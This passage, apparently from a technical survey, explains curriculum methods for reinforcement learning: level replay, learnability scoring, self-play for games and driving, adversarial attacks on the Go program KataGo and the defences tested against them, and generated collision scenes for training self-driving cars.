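Here Sᵢ is the level's share of the replays based on score, Tᵢ is its share based on time, and ρ sets the balance between them. To find Sᵢ, the program ranks the levels from highest score to lowest, gives each a weight of (1/rank)^(1/β), and divides by the total weight. Tᵢ is the number of episodes since the policy last played the level, divided by the total for all levels. The table shows a store of three levels, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.3:

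| Rank by score | Episodes since last played | Share by score | Share by time | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 55% | 10% | 41% |
| 2 | 20 | 27% | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 70 | 18% | 70% | 34% |

The lowest-scoring level is more likely to be chosen than the second because the policy has not played it for a long time. Its score was measured on an older version of the policy and can only be updated by playing the level again. Ranking levels by score limits the effect of one very large score. A smaller β concentrates practice on the highest-scoring levels, and with β = 0.3 the first level's share by score would be 89%.

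A variant called Robust PLR trains the policy only on replayed levels and uses new random levels only for scoring. In theory, if the scores equal true regret and training reaches equilibrium, this gives the policy the smallest possible worst-case regret. The drawback is that the policy doesn't learn from the many runs used for scoring.

True regret is usually unknown, so the score has to estimate it. Two common estimates use a network that predicts the policy's return from each point in an episode. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the best return the policy has ever had on the level and subtracts the prediction, averaged over the episode:

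MaxMC = (1/T) × Σ (R_max − Vₜ)

T is the length of the episode, R_max is the best return and Vₜ is the prediction at step t. Positive value loss (PVL) instead measures how much better the agent did than predicted, and counts stretches where it did worse as zero.

Both estimates can be wrong when the network's predictions are wrong. Suppose the best return so far on a level is 1 and the network predicts 0.6 throughout. MaxMC is then 0.4, which is about right if the policy averages 0.6. But if the policy solves the level every time, the true regret is zero and the score is still 0.4. A solvable level that the policy has never solved may have a best return and a prediction of 0, so its score is zero even though its regret is high.

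### Editing the best levels

PLR can only replay what its random generator happens to produce. ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes altered copies of good levels:

1. Either generate a random level or replay a stored one, as in PLR.
2. If the level is new, score it without training on it, and store it if the score is high enough.
3. If it is a replay, train on it and then make a few random changes to a copy, such as adding or removing a wall.
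4. Score the edited copy without training on it, and store it if the score is high enough.

Small edits can reach levels that a random generator would almost never build. Suppose a dangerous junction needs five features, and each appears independently in one random level out of ten. Only one random level in 100,000 has all five. If one edit in 50 adds a missing feature, and the store keeps every version that gains one, collecting all five takes about 250 edits. Multilevel splitting reaches rare crashes in a similar way, by copying and altering the most dangerous scenes found so far. Editing is this efficient only if each intermediate level scores well enough to stay in the store. If the junction is harmless until the fifth feature appears, the scores can't guide the search towards it.

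ACCEL trains one general policy on a single desktop graphics processor. It has the same theoretical guarantee as Robust PLR, and that guarantee likewise depends on measuring regret accurately. Edits can make a level more elaborate without making it more useful. In a later comparison on robot navigation, ACCEL's maps had the most walls but required little of the complicated turning that the robots needed to practise.

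### Learnability

A simpler score just counts successes. If the policy solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p):

| Success rate | Learnability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 |

One justification for using p(1 − p) is that p is the chance that the policy has a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it is highest where the policy is least consistent.

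A level that the policy never solves scores zero, even if the policy could learn to solve it. Suppose a car always hits the hidden child when it starts at 17 mph, but avoids her in four runs out of ten when it starts at 12 mph. The faster level scores 0 and the slower one 0.24, so the car practises at 12 mph. If this practice also lets it avoid her in one run out of ten at 17 mph, the faster level's score rises to 0.09 and the car can start practising on it. Without an easier level to practise on first, the car might never practise on the faster one, because that level scores the same as an impossible one. The problem is worse when scores are estimated from a few attempts. A policy that solves a level 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and the level would then score zero.

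Learnability also gives low scores to levels that the policy nearly always solves. A street on which the car hits someone once in 1,000 runs scores about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a car park that it gets through half the time. The formula doesn't include how severe a failure is, so an engineer who cares about rare disasters has to add that separately.

### What the regret scores really measured

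Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, compared learnability with the usual regret estimates. They built a training method on it, called sampling for learnability, which works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current policy on all of them, without training.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) for each level and keep the top 1,000.
3. Train for 50 updates on batches of 256 levels, half from this selection and half random.
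4. Throw the selection away and start again.

These are the default settings, which the researchers adjusted for some tasks. In their main test, JaxNav, a simulated robot had to cross an 11-metre-square map to a goal, sensing obstacles only with a laser scanner. Another version put four robots on the same map. The other tests were standard grid mazes and a set of three million grid-world tasks with varying rules.

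Rutherford and colleagues tested the regret estimates on 2,500 JaxNav levels, spread evenly from those that the best PLR-trained policy never solved to those it always solved. On solvable levels, regret should fall as the success rate rises, so a good estimate would correlate strongly and negatively with success. Both estimates correlated positively with it, MaxMC at 0.61 and PVL at 0.51. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, and PVL did so only weakly. The researchers suspect that the robot sees too little of the map for the network to predict returns well.

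This affected what the policies practised on. The next table describes the levels that each method had in store, averaged over training:

| Levels | Average success rate | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 69% | 0.01 |
| PLR with PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Chosen by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

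The highest possible learnability is 0.25. The levels PLR and ACCEL chose were hardly more learnable than random ones, and the policy could already solve most of them.

For the final test, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 new solvable levels and ran each policy ten times on every one. They then reran the policies on each method's worst levels, because a policy can do badly on a level by chance. The second set of runs gives the CVaR of the success rate. They also compared the methods level by level, averaging over training runs. In the table below, "almost never" means at most about 10% of attempts and "almost always" means at least about 90%.

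| Training method | One robot: levels almost never solved | Four robots: levels almost always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 179 | 7,096 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 91 | 6,843 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 85 | 4,943 |
| Sampling for learnability | 28 | 8,284 |
| True regret | 37 | not measured |

With one robot, replay (PLR) and editing (ACCEL) roughly halved the number of levels that the policy almost never solved, and sampling for learnability reduced it much further. With four robots, PLR and ACCEL did worse than random levels, and only sampling for learnability did better. The first version of the paper concluded that existing methods either failed to beat random levels or needed a lot of tuning to do so. In the grid mazes and the rule-based tasks, sampling for learnability also did better on its worst levels than the other methods did on theirs.

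The true-regret method had an unfair advantage because the researchers gave it only solvable levels, which it scored by failure rate. When they let it choose from all random levels, it did badly because it favoured impossible ones. So the theory behind regret holds up reasonably well, and the problems come from estimating regret and from not knowing which levels are solvable.

The 28 levels that policies trained on learnability almost never solved are especially relevant to rare events. Policies trained on true regret almost always solved 27 of them, while those trained on random levels, PLR or ACCEL did not reach that rate on any. We would expect this if a learnability score of zero had kept such levels out of training, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Policies trained on learnability, in turn, almost always solved 36 of the 37 levels that those trained on true regret missed.

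Further experiments showed that the improvement came from the score itself. Using learnability as the score in PLR and ACCEL improved both methods. In JaxNav and the rule-based tasks, even a cruder rule beat the regret-based methods by treating all levels with a success rate between 0 and 1 as equally good. Much of the benefit therefore comes from discarding levels that the policy always or never solves. Moving the peak of the formula from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 helped slightly in JaxNav, but moving it to 0.99 hurt performance badly.

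Rutherford and colleagues tested the method only on tasks with a clear pass or fail and no random events, and suggest using the variance of the return elsewhere. The method also requires thousands of extra runs that aren't used for training. On their fast simulator, these runs raised the training time for one robot only from about 42 to 46 minutes, but they would add much more time on a slow driving simulator. The 10,000 test levels came from the same kind of random generator as the training levels. Hand-designed maps are a little closer to unplanned events. On these, learnability did well in JaxNav, but most methods were about equal in the grid mazes.

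### Novelty and small budgets

A level can also be worth practising because it is unfamiliar. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2024) introduced a measure of unfamiliarity called CENIE. It fits a statistical model to the situations and actions in the policy's past training. It then runs the policy on a new level and gives the level a high score if the situations and actions there are improbable under the model. PLR and ACCEL can combine this score with their regret estimate.

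Selecting levels by novelty could include a solvable level that the policy has never solved, which selecting by learnability would skip. But an impossible level can be novel too. The novelty score also depends on how far the policy gets, so an unfamiliar street may score low if the car crashes in the first second.

PLR, ACCEL and sampling for learnability all assume that levels are cheap. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, instead allowed each new policy only 50 training levels. For so few levels they went back to a trained teacher, but rewarded it for the policy's progress and not for its failures. The teacher sees the policy's scores on 10 to 15 fixed test levels and chooses the settings of the next training level. Its reward is

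R = Σ (p′ᵢ − pᵢ) − η × cv

where pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the scores on test level i before and after training, cv measures how unevenly the scores changed, and η sets the penalty for unevenness. The teacher needs many examples of policies improving, so a generative model supplies imitation ones to add to the real data.

In a moon-landing game, a walking task and mazes, this teacher produced better policies than ACCEL, PAIRED or random levels. ACCEL was at a disadvantage, however, because each policy received about 1,000 updates, compared with 30,000 in ACCEL's original experiments. Training the teacher also took about 2,500 levels, so the method makes sense mainly for training many policies. The teacher also gets no direct reward for teaching skills that its few test levels don't measure, which is a problem for rare events.

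### When the learner deteriorates

Well-chosen levels are of little use if the policy's network can no longer learn from them. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* examined this in Kinetix, a large collection of randomly generated physics tasks. Policies trained with PLR achieved higher returns than those trained on random levels, but their networks had less varied internal representations and predicted less accurately which situations would turn out well.

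PLR's scores also depend on these predictions, so PLR can choose worse levels as the network deteriorates. On the most complex tasks, PLR kept prioritising levels that the policy rarely solved and could learn little from. In *No Regrets*, PLR instead favoured levels that the policy had already mastered, so the direction of the scoring error apparently depends on the task.

The researchers tried several standard remedies and settled on two. One limits the size of the network's parameters. The other has the network predict a spread of possible returns instead of a single number, which makes training less sensitive to large errors. Together they improved PLR, ACCEL and sampling for learnability without changing how these methods choose levels. They also improved training on random levels, so a shifting curriculum cannot be the only cause of the deterioration. The researchers do not claim to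 have shown that it is a cause.

The benefit grew with longer training. When the researchers extended PLR from two to five billion steps on the simplest tasks, the ordinary policy's return declined, while the stabilised policy's kept improving. In another experiment, training moved from simple tasks to medium ones and back again. The ordinary policy lost much of what it had gained on the medium tasks, but the stabilised policy retained more. Such forgetting is a particular danger with rare events, because a curriculum may stop showing a hazard once the policy can handle it, and the hazard almost never appears in ordinary driving.

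## Self-play: opponents as the source of hard situations

Domain randomisation and level replay vary settings that a designer has listed, such as floor friction or wall position. In self-play, much of the difficulty comes from other learners in the same environment, whose behaviour the designer doesn't have to specify. In *TerraZero* (2026), for example, copies of a driving policy control the other cars, so the traffic improves along with the policy.

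A learner whose opponent always matches its strength can still cycle through strategies without improving. Suppose a policy for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. Training against a copy teaches it to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, but the last is as easy to beat as the first. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) attributes such cycles to agents forgetting how to play against their own earlier versions. Fictitious self-play prevents this by drawing opponents evenly from all past versions, but the learner then spends many games beating opponents that are far too weak.

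Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses past versions less evenly. DeepMind used it in 2019 for AlphaStar, a program that reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II. The chance of playing past version B is

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where x_B is the learner's chance of beating B, the sum runs over all the candidates, and f sets the preference. The next table shows the shares of games for a learner with three past versions to play against:

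| Learner's chance of winning | Even draw | f(x) = (1 − x)² | f(x) = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The middle formula concentrates on the hardest opponents. The last is the learnability score from the previous section, applied to opponents instead of levels. AlphaStar used it for agents that would otherwise have lost nearly every game.

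AlphaStar also trained some opponents solely to expose weaknesses. Its league contained main agents, which had to do well against every opponent, and exploiters. Some exploiters trained only against the current main agents, and others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter did not have to play well overall. If it found one strange opening that beat a main agent, a frozen copy of the exploiter joined the league, and the main agents had to learn to counter it. Plain self-play would produce that opening only if the main agent happened to try it against itself.

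### One agent sets goals for another

In asymmetric self-play, two agents have different jobs. Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced a version in 2017 with agents called Alice and Bob. Alice acts for a while and stops, and Bob must then either repeat what she did or undo it. Bob earns more for finishing quickly. Alice's reward is proportional to

max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the times that Alice and Bob took. If Alice needs 10 steps and Bob needs 40, she earns 30 units. If Bob needs only 8, she earns nothing. Her best choice is therefore a task that is quick for her and still slow for Bob, and she has to find a new one whenever Bob catches up.

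OpenAI applied the idea to a simulated robot arm in 2021. One agent, Alice, moved objects around on a table, and a second agent, Bob, had to reproduce the arrangement. When Bob failed, it could learn from a recording of Alice's moves. Every arrangement was reachable because Alice had already reached it, which ruled out the impossible levels that ruin minimax training. However, Alice can set only goals that it can reach. If neither agent has learned to use a tool, no goal will require one. Similarly, PAIRED stopped building mazes that needed a key when neither of its players could use one.

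### MAESTRO: choosing the opponent and the level together

The difficulty of an opponent can depend on the level. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that an empty arena may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be hardest against a defensive one. A curriculum that picks the hardest level and the hardest opponent separately can therefore miss the hardest combination. They illustrate this with a small table of a learner's regret:

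| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Level 3 has the highest average regret of the levels, and opponent C has the highest of the opponents, but pairing them gives a regret of only 0.4. Pairing opponent A with level 1 gives 0.6, although neither stands out by its average.

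Their method, MAESTRO, extends level replay to such pairs. It keeps a population of frozen past versions of the learner, each with its own store of levels, and trains as follows:

1. Find the opponent whose store contains the level with the highest regret, and usually play against that one. Every other opponent keeps a small chance of selection.
2. Apply Robust PLR to that opponent's store: either train on a replayed level, or score a new random one and keep it if its regret is high enough.
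3. After many episodes, freeze a copy of the learner and add it to the population with an empty store.

In plain self-play, a level's regret score would go out of date whenever the opponent changed, even if the learner had not. Freezing the opponents prevents this.

Samvelyan and colleagues prove that if training reaches equilibrium in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both see everything, the learner plays an optimal strategy on every level the curriculum still uses. They leave open when training reaches such an equilibrium.

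Researchers tested MAESTRO on a laser-tag game in a grid of walls and on a two-car racing game. They compared it with six combinations of older methods, which paired either random levels or level replay with each of three kinds of self-play. The trained policies all played each other on 13 human-designed laser-tag levels and 21 Formula 1 circuits, none of which had appeared in their training. MAESTRO had the highest average return in both games. It also beat specialists that had trained for the same number of updates on a single test level or circuit.

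MAESTRO's curriculum changed in a way that nobody had programmed. Laser-tag levels first grew larger and filled with walls. Once better opponents joined the population, the levels shrank, which forced the players to meet sooner. In tests, MAESTRO's policies coped with new levels and with opponents from other training runs, but none of those opponents had trained specifically to beat the finished MAESTRO policy.

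### Driving learned from self-play alone

The strongest positive result comes from traffic, where the other agents are mostly heading for their own destinations rather than trying to beat the learner. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, without recordings of human driving. One run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. At their estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000.

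Up to 150 road users share each simulated town, and one small neural network controls all of them. If they all behaved alike, the policy would learn to deal only with itself, so the program randomises each one:

- The length ranges from 0.8 to 7 metres and the width from 0.8 to 3 metres, so the same network controls pedestrians, bicycles and large vehicles.
- The rewards have random weights. The penalty for a collision ranges from 0 to 3, with an extra charge for speed, and the penalty for running a red light from 0 to 1. Some agents drive cautiously, some tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.
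- Acceleration, top speed and the response to steering also vary.

Each agent observes its own settings but not those of the others. It cannot tell in advance whether an approaching car will stop at the light, so it has to learn to handle both cases.

The researchers also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5% of agents occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. These agents receive no information about their own defect, and training excludes their experience, so the policy learns to avoid bad drivers without learning to drive like them. Traffic lights change at random intervals, and some are missing. GIGAFLOW has no scripted scenarios, but a designer chose to include these erratic drivers, so self-play is not the only source of hard situations.

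Complicated behaviour appeared gradually. In one diagnostic scene, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got through. By 100 billion, every car merged reliably.

Ordinary driving soon dominated the data, which fits Liu and Feng's argument about rarity. The program therefore estimated how much better or worse the chosen action at each step had turned out than expected, and discarded steps where the difference was tiny. This removed about 80% of the data and more than doubled the training speed. Without this filtering, the final policy did considerably worse on one of the CARLA benchmarks.

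Once real driving mistakes had become extremely rare, bugs in the simulator caused a large share of the remaining crashes. Some maps, for example, had gaps of less than a millimetre between lanes, and the simulator counted crossing one as leaving the road. The researchers had to watch videos of the crashes and fix such bugs one by one.

### How the driving policy did on tests it had not trained for

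Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy in three outside simulators without further training. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres with hand-designed hazards. nuPlan and Waymax use scenes of 8 to 14 seconds that start from recordings of real traffic. All three are closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions change what happens next. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the earlier systems in this table were specialists, designed or trained for the benchmark in question:

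| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW policy | Best earlier specialist |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, traffic that reacts | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

The Apple team reran the specialists to get their CARLA figures and devised the combined Waymax score. On Waymax, the policy collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for the best specialist, which had learned by imitating people.

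It is impressive that one policy beat the specialists on all of these tests, but some of the tests differ more from its training than others. It had trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps, so nuPlan and Waymax are better tests of how it handles unfamiliar roads. The paper's abstract describes driving "amidst human drivers", but in nuPlan and Waymax a simple rule-based model drove the other cars from recorded human starting positions. The policy had still never encountered this kind of traffic in training.

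The remaining failures are more informative about rare events. On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all 15 and judged nine unavoidable, because the other road user appeared inside the car or the sensor data were wrong. In four others, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car, and in the last two, another vehicle ran a red light. The researchers considered only five of the 187 Waymax collisions both avoidable and the policy's fault.

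"Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play" also attributes 20% of the infractions in CARLA to pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to the car. It argues that a policy could prevent these only by drastically overfitting to that type of scene. But a careful driver can prevent some of them without memorising the scene, by slowing down where somebody might run out. GIGAFLOW gave the policy little chance to learn this because it does not model hidden objects. Each car receives the positions of up to 20 of the nearest road users, whether or not anything blocks its view. A child behind a parked van would have been visible all along, so 1.6 billion kilometres of practice contained almost no examples of the Santa Monica situation.

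The paper reports that the policy averaged 17.5 years, or three million kilometres, between incidents. This was in a gentler version of GIGAFLOW, with less noise and standard traffic lights, where every driver was a copy of the policy set to drive safely. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two numbers are not comparable because American drivers share the road with strangers.

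### Reproductions and disagreements

Apple did not release its code. On 3 December 2026, the car-parts company Valeo, the research group KE:SAI and New York University published an open version, described in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, 2026). Their policy also learned only from self-play in CARLA's towns, over a trillion steps. It drove about 680,000 kilometres between infractions in self-play, but the researchers warn that this figure does not measure how it copes with unfamiliar drivers or maps.

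The announcement's claim that OpenGigaflow matches GIGAFLOW's benchmark performance is fair for CARLA's Longest6 routes, where OpenGigaflow scored 90 ± 4 against GIGAFLOW's 92. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, it scored 91.8, two points below GIGAFLOW and slightly below a rule-based planner at 92.1. These results still confirm the main finding that a policy trained without any human data can come close to the specialists on roads it has never seen.

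On nuPlan, OpenGigaflow's score drops from 91.8 to 87.5 when the other cars replay their recorded movements and do not react. The four other planners with scores on both versions all do better when the traffic does not react. One possible reason is that a policy trained among copies of itself that react to it learns to rely on others making room. Charraut and colleagues also built rare scenes, including a pedestrian who darts out and a leading car that slams on its brakes. Their videos of these scenes show that the policy can handle them, but not how often it fails.

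Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a map of a real city. These fell short of GIGAFLOW on CARLA and Waymax, partly because they had learned to exploit the rewards at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs. Self-play exposes a policy to hard traffic but not to the rules people expect it to follow. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, raise the related concern that policies trained only with each other can settle on conventions that work well among themselves but are incompatible with human drivers.

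It is also unclear how much the learning opponents contribute. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained as the only learner in traffic with one that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. The self-play version had no consistent advantage across six closed-loop tests, even after twice as many training updates. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) found a benefit for cars that drive from camera images. A teacher trained through self-play corrected a student as it drove. Letting the student control every car instead of one raised its score by 3.1 points on a test with realistic images, and it beat plain imitation by 14.6 points. Some of the 3.1 points may come from the extra data, since every car then supplies training examples.

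The Apple paper cannot settle how much it matters that the opponents learn. Its comparisons remove noise, randomisation and data filtering, but none replaces the self-play traffic with scripted cars. The very large scale and the deliberately varied driving styles may matter as much as the opponents' learning.

### How a superhuman Go program lost to a simple trick

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing itself and is far stronger than any human. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an attacker that beat it in 97% of games, although the same attacker loses to human amateurs. Self-play left this weakness even though Go looks like the ideal case for it, since the rules are fixed, an attacker can only make legal moves, and every opponent is trying to win.

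Go players take turns placing stones, and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. In the "cyclic" attack, the attacker keeps a small group of stones alive while KataGo's stones form a ring around it, then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo misjudges the danger and loses the whole ring. It could have saved the ring by capturing the small group inside, a defence that even a novice can learn quickly.

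Wang and colleagues found the attack by training an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could look up how KataGo's network would respond in any position, and it learned only from its own moves. The same attack worked against several other superhuman Go programs, and human experts can carry it out without a computer's help.

KataGo also searches ahead before each move, and each position it examines is called a "visit". About 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play. More search helps against the attack, but KataGo still lost 72% of its games with ten million visits.

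### Three ways of defending KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of the attack. The old attacker no longer won any games against the retrained KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program. The table includes two earlier results by Wang and colleagues for comparison:

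| Defending program | Visits | Attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, special positions | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, special positions | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, special positions | 512 | "Gift" | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more special positions | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 56% |
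| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Last attacker in the series | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Fresh cyclic | 81% |
| Different network architecture | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic | 78% |

The gift attack, which does not involve a ring, gets KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position makes that recapture illegal, and a group of the attacker's stones that had looked lost survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a map of the moves that the rule forbids. The gift would not have benefited KataGo even without the rule. The attack is much weaker when KataGo searches further.

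For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the defender and training the attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender until its results stopped improving, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker against the improved defender. Other researchers now run this kind of cycle between language models.

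With a moderate amount of search, each new defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained on, and it usually beat the older attackers too. To test whether the defence generalised, the researchers trained a new attacker from an early checkpoint that did not yet use the cyclic trick, and gave it no access to the defenders from earlier rounds. It found another cyclic attack and won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computing time.

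The defender's total in that percentage includes KataGo's original training. The nine rounds of defensive training account for roughly 6,600 of the total's approximately 28,300 days on a single graphics processor. Training the fresh attacker took 1,401 such days, about a fifth as many as the nine rounds.

The attacks in the series differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it. A person would see these as trivial variations on one idea, and the same defence works against all of them. The program apparently learned to recognise particular rings instead of the general danger.

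The nine-round defender also lost some of its strength in ordinary play. With equal search, the original undefended KataGo beat it in 66% of games. The researchers had accepted this risk when they devoted so many games to the attacker, and it resembles the harm from exaggerated danger in the van example.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might evaluate a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker still won 2.5% of games without adjustment, and a retrained one won 78%, so the architecture is not the main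 cause.

### What improved, and why the hole stayed open

The defences made attacks harder, though an attacker with enough computing time could still win. The original attacker generalised quickly from opponents with little search to opponents with a lot, but the fresh attacker against the nine-round defender did not. Its win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping. Stronger attacks on that defender still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, but they took 26% as much computing time as the defender had used in total, compared with about 10% for the original attack on undefended KataGo.

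Defending against one fixed attack took little computing time. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing time as training against them, so the supply of attacks limited the arms race. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of producing varied attacks, in the hope that a large enough collection would cover the whole weakness, which nine rounds of closely related attacks did not.

The researchers suspect the weakness began with a lack of diversity in self-play. A program that plays only opponents with its own strength and tendencies has little incentive to explore strange positions. If both sides evaluate a ring as safe, neither attacks it, and no game corrects the mistake. This fits the fact that many Go programs trained in similar ways share the weakness. However, the case for this explanation is mostly an argument by elimination. The researchers ruled out one type of network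 as the cause, but they acknowledge that the cause could be deep learning in general. They did not train a Go program against a varied population of opponents, though they name that as a promising approach.

AlphaStar's exploiters and GIGAFLOW's random driving styles are both attempts to provide such variety. For driving, ordinary variety may be enough to prevent many accidents, because few road users study a car to make it crash, but it is weaker protection against someone who does. Neither the MAESTRO nor the GIGAFLOW experiments tested the finished policy by training a new attacker against it, a test KataGo repeatedly failed.

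## Generated crashes and simulated worlds for self-driving cars

In self-play, dangerous traffic is a by-product of many cars learning to drive together. Engineers can also create it directly by changing one vehicle's path in a recording of real traffic until that vehicle threatens the car they are training. This keeps the recording's realistic road and surroundings while adding the danger that recordings rarely contain.

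### Bending a recorded path towards a collision

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, built a training loop around this idea. They used nine-second scenes from a public Waymo dataset, which marks one other road user in each scene as relevant to the recording car. The first second of the scene stays as it was. For the rest, the program does the following:

1. A network that predicts traffic proposes 32 paths the other vehicle might take, each with a probability.
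2. The program lays each path over the learner's last five drives through the scene and checks where the two cars would collide.
3. It replays the scene with the highest-scoring path.
4. The learner drives through the scene and trains on the result, and the new drive replaces the oldest of the five.

The score of a path Y is

S(Y) = P(Y) × Σ P(Zⱼ) × α^kⱼ

where P(Y) is the path's predicted probability, P(Zⱼ) is how likely the policy was to drive as it did on drive j, and kⱼ is the time step of the collision. Drives without a collision add nothing to the sum. The team set α to 0.99, which slightly favours early collisions because predictions get less reliable with time.

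If the five drives are equally likely and we ignore α, a path that has a 10% probability and would hit the learner on one drive scores 0.02. A path that has a 5% probability and would hit it on four drives scores 0.04, so the program picks that one. A swerve with a 0.1% probability scores only 0.001, even if it would hit the learner on all five drives.

This takes about 3.3 seconds per scene. An earlier method, STRIVE, caused crashes about as often but took two and a half minutes per scene, which is too slow for a loop with thousands of episodes. In the faster method, however, the attacking car keeps to its chosen path even if the learner brakes or swerves.

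Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 400 scenes and tested them on 100 others, first with the recorded traffic and then with newly generated attacks:

| Training scenes | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, generated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
| Attacks prepared before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
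| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% |

Attacks that adapted to the learner's current behavior worked better than attacks prepared in advance. The rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but the car covered about ten percentage points less of its route, showing the same overcaution as the car that learned to stop at every parked van.

The last column favours CAT, which generated those attacks, so the result in recorded traffic is more convincing. The best policy still crashed in 13% of scenes in recorded traffic. GIGAFLOW's policy, which had far more practice, collided in 0.43% of scenes in a different test built from recordings. CAT's experiments therefore show the effect of training a fairly poor driver on generated crashes.

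### Keeping the crashes avoidable

A program that searches only for collisions will sometimes produce unavoidable ones, such as a car swerving into the learner from the next lane. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such scenes by retraining the network that proposes the paths. Their method, AlignADV, then chooses attacks the same way CAT does.

The researchers used a rule-based expert driver to judge which attacks were avoidable. The expert is given the exact future path of every other vehicle. It brakes hard if it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. The researchers ran it against the 32 proposed paths for a scene and counted a path as avoidable if the expert had no collision and completed at least 85% of its route.

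They then paired avoidable paths with unavoidable ones and tuned the network with direct preference optimisation, a technique that developers also use to train language models on human preferences. For an avoidable path w and an unavoidable path l, the training loss is

L = −log σ(β × [log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l))])

G is the probability under the network being tuned, G₀ is the probability under the original network, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.05. The loss falls when the network being tuned makes the avoidable path more likely, or the unavoidable one less likely, than the original network did. If the expert failed on all 32 paths, the researchers preferred those on which it got further.

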